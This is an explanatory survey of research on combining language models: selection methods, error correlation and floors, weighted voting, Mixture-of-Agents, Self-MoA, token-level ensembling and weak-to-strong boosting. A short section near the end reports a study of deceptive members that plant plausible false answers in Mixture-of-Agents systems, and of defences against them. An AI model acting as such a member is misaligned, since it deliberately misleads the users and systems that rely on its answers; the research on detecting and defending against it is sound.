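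Maximum relevance and minimum redundancy (mRMR), an older rule for choosing inputs to a classifier, uses only the first two terms. It would give B a score of −0.32, ranking it below a coin flip, which scores zero. The third term corrects this excessive penalty for similar models.

Shared errors can be informative. Suppose a model with 60% accuracy is never right when a model with 90% accuracy is wrong. Any disagreement then means that the stronger model is right, and the weaker one adds 0.05 bits of information, compared with 0.01 if its errors were independent. The stronger model's answer is still the best choice on every question, so added information can make a combiner more certain without making it more accurate.

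### Tests on medicine, general knowledge and film reviews

Turkmen and colleagues tested the method on MedMCQA (medical exam questions), MMLU and film reviews from IMDB, which were either positive or negative. They turned each multiple-choice question into two statements, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer, and asked models to reply "True" or "False" without reasoning.

They used 80% of each dataset to choose the members and build the combiner, and the other 20% to test the result. The combiner is a lookup table. For each pattern of members' answers, such as true-true-false, it returns the correct answer that occurred more often with that pattern in the 80%. The results below are averages over 30 tests, with ensembles of five models for MedMCQA and six for the others.

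| Dataset | Best single model | Most accurate models, lookup table | Most accurate models, majority vote | Greedy choice, lookup table | Whole pool, lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 82.9% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 83.7% | 81.2% |
| MMLU | 84.9% | 85.1% | 85.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| IMDB | 96.5% | 96.1% | 96.4% | 96.7% | 95.9% |

The greedy ensembles gained 0.8, 1.0 and 0.2 points over the best single model. These gains are small, but the comparison is fair because the researchers chose both the ensemble and the best model before testing them on held-out questions. On MMLU, the greedy ensemble beat a simple vote of the six most accurate models by only 0.4 points. The table shows the sizes at which the greedy method did best or tied for best, but with three members on IMDB it did worse than choosing the three most accurate models (96.4% against 96.6%).

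For MedMCQA, the search typically chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235b, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The four most accurate models all came from OpenAI, and their errors were more correlated with each other than with those of other companies' models. The mRMR rule chose Llama-3.1-8b second and GPT-4.1-nano third, although they were the two least accurate models in the pool. A majority vote of its first three choices was wrong on 23.1% of statements, compared with 17.2% for the three most accurate models. Kim's audit warns of this failure. The tests did not include focal-diversity pruning.

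In theory, adding a model cannot reduce the available information, but the whole pool still did worse than its best member because a lookup table for 12 models has 4,096 entries, many of which rarely or never occur in about 6,700 labelled statements. A vote weighted by accuracy needs far less data, but it scored only 81.8% with all 12 models on MedMCQA, probably because the weights are calculated as if the models' errors were independent.

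The reported results therefore required thousands of labelled examples. The training and test questions always came from the same dataset, so the gains are in-distribution.

### An error floor that more models cannot remove

To explain why larger ensembles stop improving, Turkmen and colleagues use a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that describes correlations separately from individual error rates. In the simplest version, each model has a hidden score on each question:

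$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j.$$

Here U is the same for every model and can be read as how easy the question is. $\xi_j$ is chance variation specific to model j. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two models' scores. A model gets the question wrong if its score falls below a threshold set to give its overall error rate.

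As the number of models grows, their individual variation averages out but U does not. If a question is hard enough that each model is more likely to be wrong than right, a vote of infinitely many models will be wrong. With α as each model's accuracy and Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the error rate approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

For models with 80% accuracy, this floor is 4.6% if ρ is 0.25 and 12.8% if ρ is 0.55. It falls toward zero as ρ approaches zero, and rises toward 20%, the error rate of a single model, as ρ approaches one.

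The formula assumes that all models are equally accurate and equally correlated, so it does not set a limit for real pools. The MedMCQA models had an average accuracy of 74.6% and an average ρ of 0.55, which gives an error floor of 18.6%. The greedy ensemble of five had an error rate of 16.3%, and even the best single model had an error rate below the floor. The formula still explains why adding more models of the same kind eventually stops helping.

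Turkmen and colleagues fitted a fuller copula, with a separate correlation for each pair of models, and it closely matched how many models failed together on each question. Chen found a worse fit in a pool of 67 models from 21 providers. On MATH-500, a set of math problems without answer options, all the models failed together on 5.2% of problems, while a copula fitted to every pair predicted 2.3%.

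Chen's explanation is that there are some questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose 5% of questions are of this kind, and models fail independently on 20% of the others. Two models then both fail on 8.8% of questions, and five all fail on 5.03%. Adding models cannot bring the share below 5%, whereas in a Gaussian copula it eventually falls to zero. In Chen's data, a simpler copula with a single correlation fitted pairs of models exactly but underestimated how often the full pool failed together by a factor of about 2.5. Turkmen and colleagues may have seen no problem because they used only 12 or 13 models and true-or-false questions.

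The copula's predictions also depend on which correlation is used. The copula requires the correlation between hidden scores, which was 0.78 on MATH-500. The ordinary correlation between models' right-or-wrong results was only 0.53, and an earlier version of Chen's analysis, which used this figure, found joint failures to be 32 times as common as predicted.

### The ceiling set by questions every model misses

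Votes, routers and cascades all return an answer that some member gave, so they fail whenever every member fails. Their accuracy therefore cannot exceed the oracle accuracy, which is 100% minus the joint failure rate (the share of questions that every member fails). Only a combiner that writes a new answer could exceed this limit.

| Benchmark | Models | Questions | All models wrong | Best single model | Ceiling |
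|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 5.2% | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 7.9% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0% | 84.6% | 100% |

The MATH-500 figure comes from only 17 problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Faulty answer keys or grading errors on a few of these problems would noticeably change the ceiling. The best model's 83.6% seems low for a frontier model in 2026, which could mean the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong. Chen acknowledges that the grading can penalise long outputs.

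Chen proposes using the ceiling to decide whether a combination is worth building. With 95% confidence limits, the joint failure rate on MATH-500, the share of questions that every model fails, is at least 3.0%, so no router or vote could gain more than 13.4 points over the best model's measured score. If running the extra models costs more than that gain is worth, there is no need to build the system. Measuring the joint failure rate requires correct answers and every model's output, although Chen describes the test as free and, in one passage, as needing no labels.

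Chen's routers fell far short of the ceiling. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3% and the ceiling was 96.7%. Chen trained a router on part of the data and tested it on the rest, where it scored 90.6% and the best single model scored 90.1%. Two more elaborate routers did worse than the best single model. GPT-5-mini, given each question and a summary of every model's strengths, chose the best single model every time, so it did no better than that model alone.

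Combining models did help when they were similarly accurate. Chen's comparison of three different models with three answers from the best one, described earlier, drew on six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers. The different models scored higher in all 60 random divisions of the data, by 1 to 5 points and by 2.7 on average. The result therefore doesn't depend on one lucky split, but it may not hold for other models or questions, because the divisions all reuse the same ones.

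Combining different models can beat repeated answers from one model without beating a single answer. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026) reports one test, on questions that require evidence from several documents, in which adding a different model scored 9.3 points higher than adding a duplicate of the first. The combination of different models scored 3.0 points below the direct answer, but this difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

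### When a second model's votes help

After choosing the members, a user still has to decide how much weight to give each. Ali works this out for a stronger and a weaker model that both answer each question many times. Compared with using the stronger model alone, combining their answers could correct an error on questions where only the weaker model's most common answer is right, but could introduce one where only the stronger model's is right.

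Models A and C from the earlier example have 15 possible rescues and 20 questions open to damage. The gap of five is exactly the difference in their accuracy, and this holds for any pair. If r is the share of possible rescues and d the share open to damage, the gain from combining them is approximately

$$\text{gain} \approx (\text{rate of successful rescues}) \times r - (\text{rate of damage}) \times d.$$

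A and C therefore gain only if the vote rescues wrong answers at more than 20/15, or 1.33, times the rate at which it damages correct ones. This can happen if the stronger model's answers vary more when it is wrong, because the weaker model's votes can then change the result. If the vote rescues half of the 15 questions and damages a fifth of the 20, the gain is 7.5 − 4 = 3.5 points. A and B have four questions of each kind, so even a perfect selector could gain only four points.

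The number of possible rescues follows from the two accuracies and the adjusted correlation described earlier:

$$r = q(1-p)(1-\phi_{\text{adj}}),$$

where p is the stronger model's accuracy, q is the weaker model's, and $\phi_{\text{adj}}$ is the adjusted correlation. For C, $\phi_{\text{adj}}$ is 0 and r is 0.75 × 0.2 = 15%. For B it is 0.75, which leaves 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 4%. In this formula, dependence affects the gain only together with accuracy, which helps explain why the plain correlation predicted so little in Ali's data.

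Ali set the two rates in the gain formula on SuperGPQA and kept them fixed for the other two datasets, which is a stronger test than a random split of one dataset. However, a user still needs labelled questions from the new task to measure the models' accuracies and overlap, and Ali's rule chooses the best vote weight on the same questions used to score it.

### Weights without labelled answers

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, try to set weights without any correct answers. They start from the ideal case, in which the members' accuracies are known and their errors are independent. For questions with K options, they prove that the best weight for a model with accuracy x is

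$$w = \log\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}.$$

With two options, this is the AdaBoost weight. With four, a 90% model gets a weight of 3.30 and a 70% model gets 1.95, so two 70% models that agree can outvote the 90% model, which they cannot do on yes-or-no questions. Two independent models rarely choose the same wrong option when there are three to choose from, so their agreement is better evidence. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the options, this weighted vote scores 92.2%, which is 2.2 points more than the 90% model alone.

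That gain depends on the assumption about wrong answers. If the two weaker models always chose the same wrong option when both erred, the same weights would give 86.8%, a loss of 3.2 points. Real models often choose the same wrong option, as the Helm leaderboard results showed.

Accuracies are usually unknown without labels, so Ai and colleagues estimate them from how often models agree, in a version they call OW-L. Suppose three independent models answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%. The first model agrees with each of the others on 66% of questions, and the other two agree with each other on 58%. If all three are better than chance, no other accuracies would produce those rates, so the accuracies can be calculated from them.

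Shared errors can make this calculation badly wrong. If the two 70% models are identical, they agree on every question, and each agrees with the 90% model on 66%. Working backwards from these agreement rates gives the identical models an accuracy of 100% and the strong model 66%. Ai and colleagues say their theory extends to dependent errors, but agreement alone is not enough to tell whether two models are both reliable or make the same mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows that, when judges' errors are dependent, rules that assume independence can remain worse than the best possible rule no matter how many judges are added. It recommends modelling the dependence and giving less weight to agreement that comes from a shared failure.

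A second method, Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP), uses agreement more directly. For each option, it counts the votes and subtracts the number expected if the other members had answered differently. Suppose two models are always right and two guess at random on yes-or-no questions. On a quarter of questions, both guessers are wrong and the vote ties two to two. The reliable models always agree, so a vote from one would be unexpected if the other had answered differently. ISP therefore chooses their answer and is always right, while a majority vote that breaks ties at random scores 87.5%.

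Ai and colleagues tested the methods with GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. The task in UltraFeedback is to judge which of two responses is better. The third dataset comes from ARMMAN, a non-profit organisation, and the task is to predict which women will drop out of a telephone programme on maternal health.

| Dataset | Majority vote | ISP | OW-L | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
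| UltraFeedback | 72.21% | 73.26% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
| MMLU | 89.32% | 90.01% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| ARMMAN | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

OW-L beat the majority vote on all three datasets. It beat the best single member by 0.5 points on two of them but trailed it by 0.65 points on MMLU. The researchers consider the best single model an unfair baseline because finding it requires labels. This is reasonable when no labels are available, but a modest set of labelled questions might be enough to choose a model that beats the ensemble on MMLU.

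Some of weighted voting's advantage over majority voting may come from breaking ties, which are common with four members. In a simulation of four models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on yes-or-no questions, voting with the ideal weights scored 91.4% and majority voting scored 85.1%. The three weaker models' weights add up to more than the strongest model's, so the weighted vote never overturns a three-to-one majority. The entire gain comes from two-two ties, which the majority vote settled at random.

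These methods use the questions they are answering to estimate how often each pair of models agrees, so they need a large enough batch of questions. This does not leak correct answers, because the methods never see them.

### Weights for repeated sampling

If the correct answers are available, one can instead search directly for the best weights. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, study a system that samples answers from several models indefinitely and returns the most common one. For each sample, it picks a model at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. Putting all the weight on the most accurate model is best when there is only one sample, but a mixture can do better when there are many.

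Suppose model A answers one problem correctly in 40% of attempts and another in 80%, while model B's rates are 70% and 35%. All wrong attempts at a problem give the same answer. With repeated voting, each model alone solves only one of the problems. If A supplies a share w of the samples, the vote solves the first problem when w is below two thirds and the second when w is above one third, so any share between these values solves both.

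With more models, each problem also has a region of weights that solves it, and the best weights lie where the most regions overlap. Komiyama and colleagues find these weights with a mixed-integer linear programme, a standard optimisation method for problems with both yes-or-no choices and continuous quantities. If many weights are equally good, they choose a point far from the boundaries, because real systems draw a limited number of samples, so the share of each answer fluctuates. To save computation, their system stops sampling once the leading answer is sufficiently likely to stay ahead.

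On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, repeated voting scored 90.0% with GPT-OSS-20B, 73.0% with Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 and 93.3% with the two combined. The competition has 30 problems, so the ensemble solved one more than its best member. Komiyama and colleagues report that optimised weights beat both equal weights and the best single model across 11 models and four benchmarks.

Optimising the weights requires the correct answer to each problem and an estimate of how often each model gives each answer. The researchers based this estimate on at least 80 generated answers per model and problem. Because the optimisation maximises the number of correct answers on these problems, no other weights could score higher on them. With 30 problems and several adjustable weights, an extra correct answer could easily be a coincidence, and only a test on other problems can show whether the weights still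 help.

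## Mixture-of-Agents: merging different models or repeating the best one

Komiyama and colleagues' repeated votes need answers that can match exactly, such as solutions to mathematics problems. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined essays and other long answers by having language models read one another's work and write improved versions. They argued that the answers should come from different models. Later researchers often got better results by asking the best model several times instead.

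### How the layers work

In the first layer of a Mixture-of-Agents (MoA) system, several models, called proposers, answer the user's question independently. Each model in the second layer receives the question and all the first layer's answers, with instructions to combine these answers into one better response and to remember that some may be biased or wrong. Further layers can repeat this step. In the last layer, a single model, called the aggregator, writes the final answer.

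The standard system has three layers and uses six open models from 2024 or earlier, including WizardLM-2-8x22B, Qwen1.5-110B and Llama-3-70B. It makes 13 model calls per question, six in each of the first two layers and one in the last. A two-layer version makes seven. Unlike LLM-TOPLA's combiner, the aggregator needs no training, so MoA works without labelled data. The drawback is that the user sees nothing until the last layer starts to write.

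Wang and colleagues tested MoA mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 realistic requests. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each response with one from a version of GPT-4 and estimates the probability that the tested system's response is better. Such judges favour long answers, so the main score is a win rate corrected for length. On this measure, the three-layer system scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o and 51.3% for WizardLM, the system's best member. Without the correction, however, WizardLM scored 62.3% and MoA 59.8%, so which of the two does better depends on how the benchmark treats long answers.

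The aggregator seems to do more than pick a good answer. When Wang and colleagues had a model choose one of the proposers' answers instead of writing a new one, the win rate was clearly lower. In one example, about the song "Smooth", the aggregator's answer combined the song's 12 weeks at the top of the American charts, from one proposer, with details of which musicians had collaborated on it, from another. An aggregator that can combine answers like this is not bound by the oracle accuracy that limits votes and routers.

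To test whether diversity mattered, the researchers compared six different proposers with six answers from one model, using two layers and Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator. The different models scored 61.3% and the single model 56.7%. The researchers did not say which model they had repeated, but it was probably Qwen1.5-110B, which also scored 56.7% in a separate test of each model as a proposer. WizardLM scored 63.8% in the same test. If the two tests used the same set-up, repeating WizardLM, the best proposer, had already beaten combining six different models in the original experiments.

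### Repeating the best model

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) made this comparison directly in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. Their variant, Self-MoA, takes several answers from the strongest model and gives them to an aggregator with the same instructions as before. The answers differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choices are.

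| System on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Model calls | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM alone | 1 | 53.1% |
| Six different models, two layers | 7 | 59.1% |
| Six different models, three layers | 13 | 65.4% |
| Six WizardLM answers, two layers | 7 | 65.7% |

Two-layer Self-MoA beat the two-layer mixed system by 6.6 points with the same number of calls. Its lead over the three-layer mixed system was only 0.3 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.6 points Wang and colleagues measured between runs. On MT-Bench, another benchmark judged by GPT-4, the three-layer mixture did slightly better (9.25 out of 10 against 9.13). Repeating the best model in two layers therefore seems to give about the same quality as mixing models in three, with fewer calls.

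Li and colleagues also had the aggregator pick the most consistent answer instead of writing a new one. This gave 53.8% with different models and 60.2% with WizardLM. Writing a new answer added a little over five points to either system. Replacing the mixed proposers with WizardLM added about six and a half points under either method, so the two improvements seem largely separate.

Self-MoA still used two models in these tests, since WizardLM wrote the answers and Qwen1.5-110B merged them. In a later test, two fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-9b each wrote four answers per question and merged their own answers. Their win rates rose from 76.7% to 78.5% and from 72.4% to 75.0%, so a model can also gain from merging its own answers.

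Because win rates depend on the judge's preferences, the researchers repeated the comparison on questions with definite answers. They chose three small models with different strengths. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was best on a corrected subset of MMLU, and Qwen2-Math-7B was best on MATH, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite was best on CRUX, which tests whether a model can work out what short programs do. The researchers filled six proposer slots with 13 mixtures of these models, such as two answers from each or four from one and two from another. Qwen2-7B-Instruct merged the answers, except in the last column.

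| Benchmark | Best single model, one answer | Best of the 13 mixtures | Best model repeated | Best model repeated and merging its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| CRUX | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% | 52.6% |
| MATH | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% | 69.8% |

Repetition beat every mixture on all three benchmarks. On CRUX and MATH, even the best mixture did worse than a single answer from the right specialist. On MATH, however, repetition scored only 0.2 points higher than a single answer when the mathematics model merged its own answers, and more than a point lower than a single answer when the weaker general model merged them.

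Li and colleagues report that Self-MoA beats mixing different models by 3.8 points on average, but this includes the benefit of switching to a better aggregator for each task. With the same aggregator, the advantage is 2.7 points. Both figures assume the user knows which model is best at each task.

### What quality and diversity contribute

To explain the result, Li and colleagues varied both the mixture and the temperature, which gave more than 70 combinations per benchmark. They measured quality q as the proposers' average accuracy. For diversity d they used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set contains. For six answers it runs from 1, when all are identical, to 6, when they have nothing in common. They then fitted the accuracy t of the merged answer with

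$$t = \alpha q + \beta d + \gamma.$$

They rescaled quality (q) and diversity (d) to units of one standard deviation, so each coefficient is the change in accuracy, in points, when that variable rises by one standard deviation and the other stays fixed.

| Benchmark | Quality, α | Diversity, β | Variation explained | Rise in diversity needed to offset a one-unit fall in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
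| MMLU | 2.56 | 1.84 | 77% | 1.4 units |
| CRUX | 4.55 | 1.42 | 69% | 3.2 units |
| MATH | 4.72 | 2.84 | 76% | 1.7 units |

On MATH, a new proposer that raised diversity by one unit and lowered quality by one unit would reduce the score by 4.72 − 2.84 = 1.88 points. This is the main argument against mixing strong models with weak ones. But the diversity coefficient is positive on all three benchmarks, so diversity helps when quality doesn't fall. Kim also found a positive association for disagreement among voting models after adjusting for their accuracy.

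The exchange rates in the last column may not apply elsewhere, because a standard deviation depends on which mixtures the researchers tested, and all of these used the same three models. Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure of quality if the aggregator relies more on good answers than on bad ones. Giving the best proposers more weight raised the share of variation explained on MMLU from 77% to about 90%, but lowered it on MATH, where the aggregator was weak.

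### When mixing wins

Mixing had a slight advantage when the user could not know which specialist suited a question. Li and colleagues simulated this by averaging the scores on MMLU, CRUX and MATH. Repeating DeepSeek-Coder, the best model on average, scored 59.7%. Two of the 13 mixtures did better, by 0.2 and 0.4 points. Their leads grew to 0.6 and 0.7 points when the researchers gave less weight to CRUX, where scores varied most.

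Li and colleagues also tried two models with almost equal accuracy on MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B (66.4%) and Qwen2-7B (66.2%), using Qwen as the aggregator. Merging six Llama answers gave 71.3%, three answers from each model gave 70.7%, and six Qwen answers gave 69.0%. They count this as another case where repeating one model beats mixing models. But the best system used Llama to propose answers and Qwen to merge them, while the only system that used a single model throughout scored lowest. A difference between the proposers and the aggregator may therefore matter as much as diversity among the proposers.

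A sequential version of Self-MoA gave clearer support for mixing. It merges answers in small batches and includes each result in the next batch, so it can use more answers than the aggregator's input can hold. After it had merged 30 Qwen answers, adding answers from Llama raised accuracy by about 2 points. Adding answers from DeepSeek-Coder, which was about 5 points weaker than Qwen, lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points. Chen also found that combining different models worked better than repeatedly sampling one model when the models had similar accuracies.

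### Choosing proposers to suit the aggregator

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* that selecting proposers by accuracy or diversity ignores what the aggregator already knows. In their artificial example, the aggregator has its own guess on a yes-or-no question. Proposers A and B are each right only half the time, but the aggregator's guess is right whenever A and B agree with each other and wrong whenever they differ. An aggregator that knows this rule can always answer correctly by keeping its guess when they agree and flipping it when they differ, even though their answers alone carry no information about the correct one.

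Two other proposers, each 80% accurate and independent of each other, look far more useful. Turkmen and colleagues' information measure would choose them. But with them the aggregator would be right only 92.8% of the time. (Zhang and colleagues put this at 80% because they overlook the aggregator's own guess, which is right 90% of the time in their example. The argument still holds.)

Their practical method treats each combination of a model and a prompt as a separate proposer. Eight models and five prompts give 40 proposers, from which the method chooses five. The version with the best overall results, model-first greedy, uses questions with known answers and works as follows:

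1. Try adding each model to the current group, switching among its prompts at random from question to question.
2. Run the aggregator on each enlarged group and keep the model that gives the highest accuracy.
3. Choose that model's best prompt.
4. Repeat until the group has five proposers.

With 400 labelled questions, this takes 16,000 aggregator calls. Another method uses only 1,200 to estimate how often the aggregator is right when none, one, two or more of its five inputs are correct. It then looks for proposers whose pattern of right and wrong answers suits the aggregator. Answers from a single model tend to be all correct or all wrong, while very diverse groups often give a mix. A mix is useful only if the aggregator can find the right answer without needing a large majority of correct inputs.

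One experiment on MMLU-Pro removed the strongest model from the pool and used AceReason-Nemotron as the aggregator. Accuracy was 0.687 when AceReason merged answers from all the proposers, and 0.664 when it merged five answers from the best remaining model, Qwen3-32B, one for each prompt. Model-first greedy scored higher than both, at 0.711.

The ranking changed in other settings. With the strongest model, Sky-T1-32B, back in the pool, model-first greedy scored 73.8%, less than taking the five most accurate proposers (74.6%). The method that needs less compute scored 76.5%. When Aya-expanse-32b replaced AceReason as the aggregator, repeating Sky-T1 gave the best result, 52.4%. But Sky-T1 scored up to 65.7% with a single answer, so every combination with this aggregator was worse than the best member.

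Zhang and colleagues also report results from votes weighted by each proposer's accuracy, which helps separate the effect of the choice of proposers from that of the aggregator's quality. The table shows results for the full pool. CLadder tests causal reasoning with yes-or-no questions, and AIME here refers to a set of about 1,600 competition mathematics problems with five answer options each.

| Benchmark | Best single proposer | Best model's five answers, merged | Best model's five answers, vote | One answer from each of eight models, vote | Model-first greedy, merged |
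|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 50.4% | 34.9% | 58.0% | 59.7% | 65.4% |
| CLadder | 80.3% | 78.6% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 81.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.7% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 74.0% | 73.8% |

On every benchmark, voting over the best model's five answers worked better than merging them. The difference was largest on AIME, where the aggregator, Aya, solved only about a quarter of the problems alone. Li and colleagues got their best results when the strongest model merged its own answers, so a test with Aya or AceReason as the aggregator understates how well repeating the best model can work.

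Voting over one answer from each of eight different models beat voting over five answers from the best model by 0.3 to 1.7 points, although the first vote also had three more answers. Model-first greedy was clearly ahead of both votes only on AIME, where a weighted vote of all 40 proposers came close to it (64.4%). The method's main benefit may therefore be that it needs only five proposers for each new question, though it first requires a compute-heavy search.

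### Several readings of one question

Another way to get varied answers from one model is to vary the question. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, Rosales and Miret (2025) judged a third of a sample from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, to be ambiguous. They had GPT-3.5 write three interpretations of each question, asked one model to answer all three, and took a majority vote. They compared this with a vote among three different models answering the same interpretation. They tested both methods with three GPT models and three Llama models, on BoolQ and two similar datasets.

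With GPT models, the vote across models scored 3.7 points below its best member on average, and the vote across interpretations scored 1.4 points below. With Llama models, the vote across models lost 10.5 points and the vote across interpretations gained 11.1. Rosales and Miret conclude that varying the interpretation works better than varying the model.

Llama 2's large gain on BoolQ is less impressive given its low starting scores. It scored below 10% on every individual interpretation, where random guessing would score about 50%. Many of its answers were probably unreadable or noncommittal, which counted as wrong. The vote raised its score to 39.4%, still below the 46.5% it got on the original question.

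On two of the three datasets, GPT-4 also scored higher on the original questions than any of the votes did, with 80.4% on BoolQ and 74.9% on StrategyQA. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, interpretations raised its score from 68.5% to 81.8%. The method may therefore suit some kinds of question, but rewriting a question that a strong model already understands can introduce new errors.

### Inconsistent members

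A member can also spoil an ensemble through a technical fault, particularly when the ensemble averages token probabilities, which depends on a map between the members' vocabularies. In an example from Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, two models had written "epineph" and one proposed "rine", which would have completed "epinephrine". The map turned "rine" into a token that starts with a space, so the ensemble wrote "epineph rine".

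Their method, CoRE, gives less weight to probabilities that differ greatly from the average. One model is the main model and the others are assistants, whose probabilities the map translates into the main model's vocabulary. Let $p_i(v)$ be the translated probability that assistant i gives to token v, and $p^*(v)$ the plain average over all models. CoRE multiplies $p_i(v)$ by

$$s_i(v) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|p_i(v) - p^*(v)|}{\sigma}\right),$$

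with σ set to 0.5. Suppose the main model gives the right token 60% and a wrong one 10%, while a mapping error makes the assistant give them 0% and 90%. The plain averages are 30% and 50%, so the wrong token wins. The assistant's 90% is 40 points from the average, so CoRE multiplies it by exp(−0.8) = 0.45, which leaves 40%. If both models have equal weight, the right token now wins by 30% to 25%.

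CoRE also gives each model an overall weight, the sum of its $s_i(v)$ over all tokens divided by the entropy of its probabilities. Entropy is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, so models that are confident and close to the average count for more. In an ensemble of two, both models are always equally far from their average, so agreement cannot show which one is wrong and the overall weights depend only on confidence. With three models, an outlier gets less weight, which helps unless only the outlier is right.

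Zeng and colleagues added CoRE to four existing ways of combining token probabilities and tested them on six benchmarks. Average scores rose by 1.3 points for ensembles of the two best models and by 2.8 points for ensembles of the three best. The largest gain was on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where one three-model ensemble rose from 59.6% to 72.9%. CoRE also made the ensembles less sensitive to faults. Corrupting 20% of the vocabulary map lowered scores by an average of 4.3 points without CoRE and 0.4 points with it.

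Most of these gains recover accuracy that was lost when the models were combined. The best single model's score on each benchmark averages 65.3, while the ensembles with CoRE average between 64.6 and 65.8. On MMLU, none of these ensembles beat the best member. CoRE improved EVA, the most accurate ensemble method without CoRE, by only 0.3 to 0.5 points, which suggests that much of CoRE's benefit comes from correcting poor vocabulary maps. CoRE requires no extra model calls but needs access to token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

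### Deceptive members

An ensemble member that deliberately gives misleading answers is harder to detect than one that fails at random, because its answers can be confident and plausible. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* studied this problem in Mixture-of-Agents systems.

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025) reports experiments in which a single deceptive model could cancel the benefit of combining the models. Defences that need no labelled answers recovered most of the lost performance.

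A majority vote limits the harm that one such member can do. Five independent members with 80% accuracy score 94.2% by voting. If one of them always answers wrongly, at least three of the other four must be right, and accuracy falls to 81.9%, still slightly above that of a single honest member. Mixture-of-Agents has no comparable limit. Every model in the next layer reads the false answer, and the aggregator may adopt a persuasive argument even if all the other proposers disagree with it.

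## EnsemW2S: weak models trained to correct one another and teach a stronger one

The ensembles described so far combine finished models, whose errors may overlap. Another approach is to train the members to fail on different questions. EnsemW2S (W2S for "weak-to-strong"), a method by Agrawal and colleagues, trains several copies of one small model, with each copy's training focused on the previous copy's mistakes. These copies, the weak experts, then jointly label questions for a larger model, the strong student.

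### Boosting

The training scheme adapts AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm in which each new classifier focuses on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. If the first classifier is right on eight of ten examples, AdaBoost raises the weight of the two missed examples until they make up half of the total weight. A second classifier that repeated the first one's answers would then have a weighted error rate of 50%, no better than guessing, so the second classifier has to learn something different.

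The main alternative is bagging, which trains each classifier on a different random sample of the data, so the classifiers differ by chance. Boosting makes them differ by focusing them on each other's mistakes. This can backfire if the missed examples have wrong labels or are too hard to learn, because boosting keeps giving those examples more weight.

### Boosting one token at a time

A language model's answer can be mostly right, so EnsemW2S gives a weight to every token instead of every example:

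1. Give all tokens in the correct answers to the labelled questions the same weight, and measure p, the share of these tokens that the pre-trained weak model predicts wrongly.
2. Draw tokens at random, favouring those with more weight. Train a copy of the weak model on the sentences they come from, but count only the drawn tokens in the training loss.
3. Calculate the copy's error e, which is the combined weight of the tokens it predicts wrongly. Stop if e is not below p.
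4. Give the copy a weight in the ensemble, and raise the weight of the tokens it got wrong.
5. Repeat from step 2 for up to five rounds, using validation questions to decide how many copies to keep.
6. Let the copies answer the unlabelled questions together by averaging their next-token probabilities, with each copy weighted as in step 4. On multiple-choice questions, pick the option that best matches the result.
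7. Train the strong student on these answers and on the original labelled questions.

The copies share a vocabulary, so the combiner does not need the error-prone vocabulary maps that other token-level ensembles use. The method needs extra computation for training and labelling but not when the finished student is used, because the student runs alone.

A copy's weight in the ensemble is

$$\alpha = \log\frac{1-e}{e} + \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

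The first term is the AdaBoost weight. Alone, it would be negative for any copy that gets more than half of the tokens wrong, which small models often do. The second term moves the threshold from 50% to p, so a copy gets a positive weight only if its error is lower than the pre-trained model's. If p is 0.6, a copy with an error of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.405, and one with an error of 0.4 gets 0.811.

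An older extension of AdaBoost to more than two classes adds log(c − 1) instead, where c is the number of classes. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens this term is 10.8, so the same two copies would get weights of 10.8 and 11.2 and have almost equal influence. Agrawal and colleagues introduced their formula to avoid this, but the weights they list for one set of experiments with the Pythia family of models lie between 8.7 and 11.7. The new formula gives a copy with an error of 0.5 a weight of 10 only if the pre-trained model gets 99.995% of tokens wrong. The listed weights look more like those of the older formula, and they would make the combination close to a plain average.

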